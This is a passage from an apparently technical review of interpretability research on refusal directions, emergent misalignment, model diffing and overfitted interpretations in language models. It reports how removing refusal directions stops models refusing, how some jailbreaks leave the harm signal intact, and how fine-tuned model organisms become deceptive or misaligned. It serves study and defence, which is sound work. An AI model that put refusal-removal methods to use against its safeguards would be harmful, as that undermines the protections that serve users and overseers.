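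The meaning of the shared latents is also uncertain. GPT-4 labeled one of them as responding to malware and the exposure of private information when given examples about crime, but to attached media when given examples of unsupported requests. The latent may represent something both sets of examples share, such as a request the model is about to decline, or the labels may reflect little more than the examples GPT-4 was given.

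### What happens when a direction is removed

Ablation gave different results from steering. Joad and colleagues removed each direction and measured the share of previously refused requests that the model no longer refused. They report that directions from single categories transferred poorly, while a direction from a mixture of all 11 worked broadly. They take this as evidence for a shared core. The last column of the table, from their appendix, gives the average for five mixtures, each with three prompts per category.

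| Model | Directions from one category | Mixed direction, as reported in the main text | Average of five mixed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9 to 73.5% | 87.1% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1 to 39.1% | 69.5% | 37.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 to 14.1% | 81.1% | 45.8% |

The high figures in the main text come from other choices of prompts, not these mixtures. According to the appendix, Qwen's 87.1% comes from a direction built on a single safety dataset, and the figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five runs that chose prompts in another way. If the mixtures' averages are used instead, mixing clearly beats every single category only in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, the best single category beats the average mixture.

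The results also depend heavily on the choice of examples. The dataset behind Qwen's 87.1% also supplied the prompts for its general safety direction, which changed only 12.5% of refusals. Across the five mixtures in Qwen, that share ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. A low score for one direction may therefore reflect the prompts used to find it more than the kind of refusal it represents.

Gemma shows a more consistent contrast between safety refusals and other refusals. The direction with the largest effect stopped 96.9% of refusals on safety and policy grounds, but only 40.6% of refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. In another test, Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, and Gemma still declined 34 to 45% of the requests in each of the four non-safety categories, but at most 15% in any safety category. They describe this direction in the same general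 terms as the general safety direction behind the table, but that one changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, so the two can hardly be the same. Still, both tests suggest that refusals unrelated to safety depend partly on something that a safety direction does not capture.

### Whether a model refuses, and how

Joad and colleagues think both grains are right because a single direction explains whether the model refuses, while the mixture of latents explains how it refuses, including the reason it gives. In terms of causal abstraction, a causal model with one variable would be accurate for the refusal rate but would leave out the wording.

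Khindkar and Povarova's experiments from November 2026 bear on this division. Using Gemma-2-9B-IT, they added a kind of request that Joad and colleagues had not studied, questions about the model's hidden instructions. They trained one classifier to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and another to separate the questions about hidden instructions from ordinary ones. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252. The cosine similarity to the average difference between harmful and ordinary prompts was 0.68 for the first classifier's direction and 0.24 for the second's.

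Khindkar and Povarova infer that the average difference contains several components. The figure of 0.68 is weak evidence for this, because the average difference and the harmfulness classifier come from the same 20 prompts. Many directions in a 3,584-dimensional space can separate 20 points perfectly, so the two methods can give different directions even if there is only one mechanism.

Their interventions are more informative. They added the average difference for harmful requests while asking the model questions about itself that it already declined to answer. It still declined most of them but began to talk about danger and illegality. Such words and phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of equal size. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests changed the wording much less. This fits the idea that a direction can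 change how a model refuses, but the test used ten prompts, and the list of phrases included stock refusals such as "I cannot provide".

The ablation results fit less well. Removing SAE latents associated with harmful requests lowered refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Removing latents associated with self-reference lowered refusal of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, while refusal of harmful requests was still 95%. Many of the lost refusals in the self-reference case became evasive answers, so those latents seem to affect mainly the form of the response. But removing the harm latents made the model more compliant, so at least some fine-grained features affect whether the model refuses one kind of request and not another.

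Son, Kim and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026). They wrote 213 groups of four prompts, and the prompts within each group share a topic and have a similar format. One prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, so the model should admit that it does not know. Another asks for something unsafe. The other two are controls, one for each of these prompts, edited slightly so that the model can answer.

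The separate controls matter because they avoid the triangle problem. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. This is better evidence of a common component than the similarities between the 11 categories. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them, but this adds nothing new. If the cosine between two directions is c, the projection is always

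√((1 + c)/2)

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79. Even perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71.

The two kinds of refusal differ, though. A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls was 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58 to 63% accurate on the unsafe requests and their controls, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the common component. A simpler possibility is that the second classifier learned to recognize fictional names, which would not help it recognize unsafe requests.

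They describe the model as first committing to refuse and then, in its last layers, specifying why. In support, they found that the two directions differed markedly only near the end of the network. The common direction made words such as "sorry" more likely, while the difference separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". But the classifiers already performed unequally in early layers, so some information about the reason for refusing is present well before the model writes it out. Steering along the direction for either kind of refusal generally increased refusals, by amounts that varied widely between model families. The evidence that the parts specific to each kind change the stated reason is mainly examples.

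These studies support part of the division that Joad and colleagues propose. One direction can induce many kinds of refusal, and finer components influence the wording. But removing one component can leave other kinds of refusal largely in place, which is harder to reconcile with that division.

### What safety fine-tuning adds

If fine-tuning merely strengthened a refusal direction that the base model already had, the directions before and after should be similar. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) on OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from before and after chat training. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.155. Random directions matched to the model's activations almost always had a similarity below 0.070, so the base model has only a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

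Estimates from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low value. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's own direction stabilized, but its similarity to the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the base model was not gradually approaching the final direction. Directions for moral content had formed by the end of pretraining and changed much less. After chat training, their similarity to the base model's version was still about 0.76. In this model, safety training therefore built a largely new refusal direction on top of older moral representations.

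Fine-tuning may create a new refusal direction by combining old features. An earlier study found that an SAE trained on a base Gemma model could reconstruct most of the chat model's refusal direction. Joad and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Connor Kissane and colleagues, which found that base models already refuse many requests and that refusal directions from chat models work in them. The chat model's direction could still be new if these findings hold, because dissimilar vectors can have similar effects when added to a model's activations. A base model might respond to the chat model's direction even though its own contrast between refused and answered requests points elsewhere. Results from a single model family can't show how safety training works in general.

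The new direction also comes from many parts of the network. Reblitz-Richardson found that it took 67 attention heads to account for 80% of the heads' specific contribution, and that the MLPs supplied 38% of what was written at the point of decision. This fits Frank's finding that removing one gate head barely affects refusal. One direction can summarize the result of a computation spread across many components, which is partly why the coarse and fine accounts can both seem right.

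### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The usual refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Those requests differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so the direction combines harmfulness with refusal. In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated the two. According to Khindkar and Povarova's summary, the model represents harmfulness mainly at the last token of the request and refusal at the tokens that follow it, and steering along each direction affects behavior differently.

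In an appendix, Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless requests only, by comparing those that the model mistakenly refused with those that it answered. Its cosine similarity to the usual refusal direction was only about 0.10. If the usual direction mainly represented the decision to refuse, the two should be much closer. Some of these comparisons included few mistaken refusals, but the result suggests that much of what researchers call the refusal direction represents harmfulness.

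How separate the harm and refusal directions appear depends on where in the text researchers measure them, so no single measurement settles the question. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the request and the refusal direction later in the text. When both directions came from the request, the similarity was 0.98, because they were built from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49.

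Reblitz-Richardson also tested which information the decision to refuse depends on. The experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments, and swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between the two requests in each pair. Swapping 16 directions for moral content had 66% of the effect on moral judgment that swapping everything had, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Swapping the direction for harm alone had 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm and on little of the other moral information, although the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, swapping the moral directions had 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the full effect on judgment.

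The distinction between recognizing harm and refusing matters for jailbreaks. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 3, and an ordinary harmful request gets a harm score of 5 and a refusal score of 4. One jailbreak might lower both scores to 1, so that the model no longer recognizes the harm. Another might lower the refusal score to 1 but leave the harm score at 5. A researcher who tracks only refusal would see the same failure in both cases, but improving the model's recognition of harm would help only with the first. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of safety across languages, found evidence of both kinds of failure.

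Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied a jailbreak that leaves the harm signal intact. The signal was as strong for requests that the models went on to answer as for those they normally refused. This kind of jailbreak cannot alter the activations from which Kwon measured harm, so the signal's survival was expected. The informative finding is that a strong representation of harm was not enough to make the models refuse.

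In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the harm direction during the answer restored refusal for 42% of held-out requests, compared with 13% for random directions of equal size. Transferring more of the model's internal state from a normal refusal restored it for 74%. The harm direction therefore has only a partial effect, whereas adding it back should repair refusal if the only problem were that the harm signal did not reach the answer.

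Kwon also searched for a single direction that represents the decision to refuse. In the Qwen models, none of the candidates scored above 0.73 at telling refusals from compliance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none could steer the decision. A full linear classifier reached about 0.85, and Kwon concludes that the decision is distributed over several dimensions. The scores alone do not show this, because a linear classifier on one activation also uses a single direction, so the candidates may have been poor ones. The failure to steer is stronger evidence. However, Kwon did find a single direction for the decision in SmolLM2, another small model, so the number of directions involved in refusal may vary between models.

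## What finer explanations predict that a single direction does not

A researcher can find several refusal directions in a model and still lose little by tracking only one. Finer detail is worth adding if it helps predict or control something that a single direction misses. The comparison has to use new data, because an explanation with more variables nearly always fits the data used to build it better. For example, with enough latents, a researcher could match the behavior of nine fine-tuned models exactly and still be unable to predict how a tenth would behave.

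### How much there is to explain

Most studies of emergent misalignment report one number, usually the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. If all misaligned models misbehaved in the same way, this number would be enough, and a finer account would have little left to predict. EMERGE, the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tests this on 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, which makes 104 fine-tuned models. It measures eight behaviors separately: toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. If r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

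Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now shows the behavior every time. The eight shifts together are the model's profile.

The usual single rate tracks the overall size of the change well (its correlation with the average shift is 0.84). But it leaves 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained, and using 56 questions instead of 8 only lowers this to 35.8%. The rate explains 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception.

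Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the median gap on the behavior where the two differed most was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the test items for a single model are resampled. Exact ties are most likely when both rates are zero, so this result may mainly show that behavior can change even when the rate is zero. Training on insecure code and training on flawed mathematics both gave an average rate of 0.00, but the code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the mathematics raised deception by 0.31.

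Some of the unexplained 40.5% is probably measurement error or chance. Deception accounts for many of the differences between models with the same rate, and it is one of the harder behaviors to measure. The original models were already deceptive on 40 to 70% of the test items, so dividing by 1 − r magnifies small changes. In Gemma-4-31B, an average rise of 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.425. The two judge models also agreed less well with human labels on deception than on most other behaviors. In addition, each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

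An appendix reports a result that seems to favor the coarse view. Across the fine-tuned models, the eight shifts have an effective dimension of only 1.63. If λ₁ to λ₈ are the variances along the eight principal components of the shifts, then

effective dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ₈)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₈²)

The effective dimension is 1 if all the variance lies along one component and 8 if it is spread equally. The first component accounts for 77.5% of the variance and raises all eight behaviors together. The second accounts for 9.8% and consists mostly of deception. Shuffling the behavior labels raises the effective dimension to 7.38, so the behaviors move together.

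However, the calculation first subtracts each dataset's average profile from the profiles of the models trained on it. If insecure code caused deception in every model and bad medical advice caused toxicity in every model, this step would remove that difference. Only the differences among the eight models trained on the same data remain, and the models' average shifts range from 0.001 to 0.565. The figure of 1.63 therefore means that a model more susceptible to one behavior tends to be more susceptible to the rest, not that different datasets cause the same kind of misalignment.

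Measurements of behavior also can't establish how many internal causes there are. Suppose a model starts to deceive when its score along one direction passes 1, and becomes toxic when the score passes 2. Two fine-tunes with scores of 1.5 and 2.5 will have different behavior profiles, even though a single direction explains both. The single-direction explanation fails if two fine-tunes of the same model have the same score and different profiles. EMERGE doesn't measure activations, so it can't show how often this happens.

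### Spillover between neighboring features

Sparse features might also help to predict which datasets cause misalignment in the first place. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, start from superposition, the overlap between feature directions in a model that represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activation h a distance α along the direction d of an insecure-code feature:

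Δh ≈ αd

If the strength of another feature is roughly the dot product of h with its direction e, that strength changes by

e·Δh ≈ α(e·d)

When e and d have length one, e·d is their cosine similarity. A feature with a similarity of 0.2 therefore receives a fifth of the push, although no training example required this change. If that feature represents toxic language, the model may become more toxic.

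The derivation is only a rough guide to what an SAE would show. Many SAEs keep a latent at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small push may not activate it. The formula also works if e is a persona direction, so spillover is compatible with the coarse view. The dictionary contributes a way to measure the overlap before fine-tuning.

Minegishi and colleagues selected the 100 latents most correlated with insecure code and the 100 most correlated with toxic text in each of five models. The average similarity between each latent and its closest match in the other group was 0.139 to 0.303. For secure code, it was 0.044 to 0.076. The measure separates harmful data from harmless data in every model, but it is worse at predicting how much misalignment will follow. In the Gemma 2 family, similarity fell from 0.209 to 0.139 between the smallest and largest models, and misaligned answers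 fell from 97 to 6. But Llama-3.1-8B had the highest similarity, 0.303, and gave 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss-20b had a similarity of 0.168 and gave 81. Similarities from different dictionaries may not be comparable.

Minegishi and colleagues also used the geometry to filter data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic latents, and trained Gemma 2 2B on the rest. The table also gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts insecure code better.

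| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.7045 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.7657 |
| Filtered by a language model judge | 59 | 1.8195 |
| Half closest to toxic latents removed | 57 | 1.7601 |

The filter cut misaligned answers by 34.5%, to 57. The same model gave 56 after training on secure code alone, so filtering this mixture probably couldn't do much better. In the 9B model, the filter reduced the count from 62 to 27, while removing a random half reduced it to 53.

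The two-answer difference between the filter and the judge is negligible. The judge also had an unsuitable prompt, which listed violence, sexual content and criminal planning and told it to ignore merely buggy code. A judge that looked for security flaws might have done better. The perplexities favor the filter more, because the model predicted insecure code about as well after filtering as after random removal. This suggests that the filter did more than remove the insecure examples.

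It is less clear that the filter needs sparse features. According to an appendix, it scores each example by the cosine similarity between the example's activation and a toxic latent's direction, ignoring how strongly the latent is active. The score therefore uses a single direction, taken from a dictionary. Minegishi and colleagues did not compare the filter with Chen and colleagues' proposal to screen data with persona vectors. They also acknowledge that their evidence for the spillover account is mainly correlational, because they never changed the distance between two features to see whether misalignment changed.

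Knowing what a latent represents isn't always enough to predict which data will strengthen it. Vetter and colleagues traced their persona latents to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did, even in other models. The latents could be used to identify the right subject matter, but not to predict that the outcome would depend on the form of the text.

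### Dictionaries trained on two models

Unlike an SAE trained on the original model, a crosscoder can represent features that fine-tuning creates, because it learns one dictionary from both models. Let a be the original model's activation at some token and b the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token. The crosscoder encodes a and b separately, averages the results, and keeps only the strongest latents. It then reconstructs both activations from the same strengths zᵢ:

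a ≈ z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + …

b ≈ z₁q₁ + z₂q₂ + …

Each latent thus has one strength but two directions, pᵢ for the original model and qᵢ for the fine-tuned one. Their lengths show which model uses the latent:

share of the fine-tuned model = ‖qᵢ‖ / (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the latent. If pᵢ has length 0.1 and qᵢ has length 0.9, the share is 0.9, and the latent belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model. However, flaws in the crosscoder's training can make a shared latent look exclusive to one model. A crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), where subtracting one model's activations from the other's would make no sense.

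Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, because the changes are small and rare. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the latents that describe ordinary text take up most of the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 20% of the latents for shared features and added a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the models:

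‖(b − a) − Σ zᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only the other 80% of the latents, so shared features cannot account for the change. Part of the training text is each model's answers to the same general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment from medical, financial or sports advice. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences. They took the three latents that belonged most clearly to the fine-tuned model, and counted a success if steering with one of them changed the relevant behavior and the texts that most activated it made sense.

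Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder that also reserves shared latents, but lacks the new penalty, succeeded on six. A plain crosscoder succeeded on four, and another on four or five, since the paper is inconsistent. Kassem and colleagues call these three baselines SAE-based, but all are crosscoders. They did not run an ordinary SAE search like the one by Wang and colleagues, so the result shows an improvement over other crosscoders, not over sparse dictionaries in general. They also used a lenient standard for success, counting the cat model even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

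They trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama as a check for false discoveries, and every share was between 0.492 and 0.506. A harmless fine-tune would have been a more demanding control, because it also changes the activations.

In the misaligned models, the method separated two effects that an average difference would combine. Steering with one latent raised or lowered misalignment, while steering with another made the models refuse even harmless requests or, in the opposite direction, comply with harmful ones. This suggests that the fine-tuning affected refusal as well as the tendency to give bad advice, though the refusal test used only 13 prompts. The number of important latents also depends on the dictionary's size. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, the number rose from one or two to about six, each associated with a different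 harmful behavior.

Delta-Crosscoder did no better than a method without a dictionary. On a five-point scale for how well a grader could infer the purpose of the fine-tuning, the two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts. Both got the top score on the secret word, and Delta-Crosscoder did worse on the preference for cats. The comparison is loose because Kassem and colleagues used the other method's best published scores instead of running it under the same conditions.

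### What a simple average reveals

The rival is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It works as follows:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average over the passages.
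3. Translate each average into words by inserting it into a prompt that leads the model to name related tokens.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the averages and read what it writes.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista, the model advised tripling the risk.

Minder and colleagues gave these outputs to a language model agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases with up to five questions to the models, and in 82% with none. Without the activation differences, the best agent managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The 82% result weakens one advantage that Kassem and colleagues claim for Delta-Crosscoder, that it needs no interactive probing.

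But identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning is easier than explaining its effects. For the misaligned models, the agent could pass by naming the topic, such as medicine, without detecting that the advice was bad. A method can identify the purpose well and still not predict whether a model will become deceptive or toxic.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic regardless of what the text is about. To test this, they took three models trained on false facts and replaced the activation's component along the average difference with its value in the original model on the same text. This made all three models worse at predicting the training data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that replacing almost any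 direction disrupted it.

The control vectors were differences between the original model's activations at random pairs of tokens. They were a stricter control than random vectors because they are more likely to lie along directions the model uses, and they had little effect in the other two models. But the test measured prediction loss, not misaligned behavior.

If overfitting to one topic causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of both, the agents no longer identified the purpose reliably. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction in that model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. The method therefore works best on narrow fine-tunes. *How to train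 your model organism* (2026) treats a readable trace as a sign that a model organism is unrealistic.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the quirk appeared about equally often in each version. The quirk was still much easier to detect in some versions than in others. Quirks were often harder to detect when the relevant examples were part of the model's original preference training, and much harder when a fresh model had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

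Finer detail would be most useful in these cases, because the average difference reveals less. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they produced so little valid signal. The models had only about one billion parameters, and a crosscoder might have done better. But when the average difference gives a weak signal, a dictionary may not find a stronger one.

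### Comparisons still to run

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the test on new data. It compares two ways of describing how two models differ. In one, a language model reads both models' answers and summarizes the differences. The other passes the answers through a separate model with an SAE and picks out the latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Each method produced hypotheses from 1,000 prompts, and a judge checked them on 500 new ones.

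The two methods were about equally accurate but described changes at different levels of detail. When a new version of Google's Gemini used more tables, the language model reported tables, while the SAE method reported pipe and hyphen characters. For a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its users were women, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. The SAE in this study processed only finished text, so features inside the fine-tuned model might still have revealed the assumption.

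Finer explanations have been more useful for controlling models than for predicting their behavior. Restoring protective latents can realign a model, and penalizing latents or pruning weights can reduce broad misalignment while largely preserving the narrow behavior. But Drake and Eberstadt's single-direction projection also preserved most of the narrow skill. To test whether the level of detail matters, researchers would need to apply all these interventions to the same model, adjust them to remove the same amount of misalignment, and compare their other effects.

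EMERGE's 104 fine-tuned models would make a good test of which account predicts behavior better. A researcher could measure each model's shift along a persona direction and its changes in a fixed set of latents, then fit both accounts on 12 of the datasets and predict the behavior profiles for the thirteenth. If the latents predicted those profiles better, the shift along a single direction would not be enough to predict behavior.

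That result would not show whether the extra numbers need to come from a sparse dictionary. A fairer comparison would be with eight average differences, one for each behavior. If those predicted the profiles as well as the latents did, the advantage would come from using several directions rather than from sparse features.

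## How interpretations at each grain overfit

Researchers pick out a direction, a latent or a circuit because it does well on certain prompts, in one or a few models, by some measure of success. The resulting interpretation is overfitted if it fits the prompts, model or metric they used to find it but fails on new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define two properties that make this more exact. For an explanation E,

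accuracy = probability of the data used to build E, if E is true

fruitfulness = probability of new data, if E is true

An overfitted interpretation has high accuracy and low fruitfulness.

A model can also overfit its training data, which is a separate problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that this overfitting may explain the readable trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves in the activations. A researcher who finds the trace has still interpreted the model correctly. The interpretation overfits only if the researcher claims that all fine-tuning leaves such traces.

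Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, gives an example of an overfitted interpretation. A classifier used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort its wrong answers to medical questions into three kinds, with 51.4% accuracy compared with 33.3% for guessing. Liu then removed three directions from the activations, each an average difference between correct answers and one kind of wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect, so the three directions seemed to carry the information the classifier used. But when Liu computed the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Comparing with random directions could not reveal the overfitting, because the random directions had not been fitted to the data. The drop to 25.8% was also a sign of a problem,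 since losing information should not make a classifier less accurate than guessing.

### What an average difference picks up

Splitting the data works for Liu's problem because chance patterns differ between the two parts. It does not help if both parts share the same flaw. Suppose that any text about finance adds 3u to the activations, where u has length one. If 90% of the misaligned answers and 20% of the aligned ones are about finance, the average difference contains

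(0.9 − 0.2) × 3u = 2.1u

in addition to whatever it contains about misalignment. More examples from the same source will not shrink this term. The same arithmetic applies to style, format and length.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a skewed mix of topics can damage steering vectors. They built vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from examples drawn about 90% from one group of topics. Each vector was the average activation for its concept minus the average over all the concepts. With the skewed examples, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the skewed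 examples still contained information about the concept.

Researchers usually do not know which topic direction to remove, so Xenos and colleagues propose keeping only directions along which the examples of the target concept vary more than those of the other concepts. With the skewed examples, this method scored 0.543 without any topic labels. But it would also keep a quirk that only the target examples have. For instance, if the misaligned answers vary in format and all the other examples share one format, format could pass the filter.

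The model's own output can also affect the average. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that labeled pairs of statements as "entailment" or "contradiction" and made most of their mistakes on the contradictions. Nearly every correct answer on those items was therefore "contradiction", and nearly every wrong one was "entailment". A vector built from right and wrong answers mostly represents a preference for one label, even though it looks like a direction for better reasoning. Testing the vector on items with a different correct label exposes this. Using the direction of greatest variation instead of the average difference did not solve the problem, and steering with that direction lowered accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

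Overfitting to a metric is harder to notice because the prompts and the model may both be fine. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), steering seemed to change systematically with model size in a first analysis that used raw activation units, measured only the first token of the answer, and steered at one fixed depth and strength. A second analysis used a different measure of success on 24 concepts and tried all four combinations of raw or normalized units with fixed or separately chosen steering settings. None showed a significant trend with model size.

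### When longer answers looked like realignment

Response length similarly misled researchers studying emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They used 6,000 questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one written by GPT-4o. During training, they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of the eight usual test questions.

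Misalignment rose in the first phase and dropped sharply in the second, after as few as 40 safe examples. It stayed low even when the risky advice returned. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the risky advice could misalign the realigned model again. They conclude that length largely explains the apparent rapid realignment. This weakens the natural interpretation that emergent misalignment is a shallow change that a little good data can undo permanently.

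An average difference between these safe and risky answers would also have included length, so a researcher could have wrongly concluded that a direction for long answers restores alignment. Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their result counts only against a claim about how it reverses. They also worked with one model and mainly one dataset.

Matching the length of training answers does not fully isolate the effect of length, because shortening an answer also changes other things. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compared three sets of training answers: neutral ones, short ones rewritten in a more direct style, and ones cut to the same length as the short ones. Training on the cut answers had side effects between those of the other two sets, so neither length nor the rewriting alone explained the difference. Cutting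 the answers also removed hedges, lists and clarifying questions. The models trained on the cut answers still wrote answers about as long as those from models trained on neutral ones.

Rao and colleagues also examined an internal sign of emergent misalignment that Edward Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025, a sudden turn in the LoRA weights during training. If w(t) is the LoRA vector at step t, they measured

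cos(w(t + 5) − w(t), w(t − 5) − w(t))

The measure is −1 while the vector moves in a straight line and 1 if it doubles back. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment did not change at that point, and in later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly. A spike may therefore signal a change in misalignment only in the original training setup. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the spike came from a rank-one model and the misalignment scores came from a rank-32 model.

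### The best of a thousand latents

A dictionary gives researchers many candidates to test, and some will do well by luck. Suppose a researcher steers a model with 1,000 latents that have no effect at all and grades 100 answers for each. Whatever the latent, the model misbehaves in 10% of its answers. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. Most of the latents will score between 4% and 16%. But the largest of 1,000 values from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.2 standard errors above the mean, so the best latent will score about 20%. It seems to raise misbehavior by 10 points even though it does nothing.

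Scoring the winning latent on a second set of answers reveals the mistake. Its expected score there is 10%, with a standard error below 1 point if the set has 1,000 answers. Comparing the winner with random latents also reveals the mistake, but only if the random latents go through the same selection. The winner looks impressive next to the average random latent, which scores 10%, but the best of 1,000 random latents also scores about 20%.

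A researcher who cannot collect new answers can demand stronger evidence. For a single latent, 16 misaligned answers out of 100 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Dividing that level by the number of latents, a method called the Bonferroni correction, raises the requirement to 24. Correcting for multiple tests can change a conclusion, as in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, where the confidence intervals for steering in each direction excluded zero at one low strength, but neither effect was significant after the correction.

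Luck in picking the best of many latents cannot explain the largest effects of steering with latents. Vetter and colleagues tested only 29 latents in Gemma 3, and steering with the best one made 62% of answers misaligned. Luck is a more likely explanation for small effects and for claims that one latent matters slightly more than another.

The dictionary also needs a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. In a test of how well five latents together identify a property of the text, the partly random versions scored only 3 to 8% lower. A good score on this test is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the features the model uses.

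A latent's name can also overfit the examples used to choose it. Researchers usually name a latent after reading the texts that activate it most, and several names may fit those texts equally well. They can distinguish between these names by testing prompts that fit one but not another. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes one refusal-related latent as detecting unethical content based on stereotypes. Its activation was 47.9 on a prompt expressing dislike of French people and zero on a question about building a bomb, so "harmful request" would have been the wrong name. Another latent had an activation of 57.1 when a user asked the model "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 for "When are people scared?", so its activation depends on more than the topic of fear.

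### Shared concepts that look new

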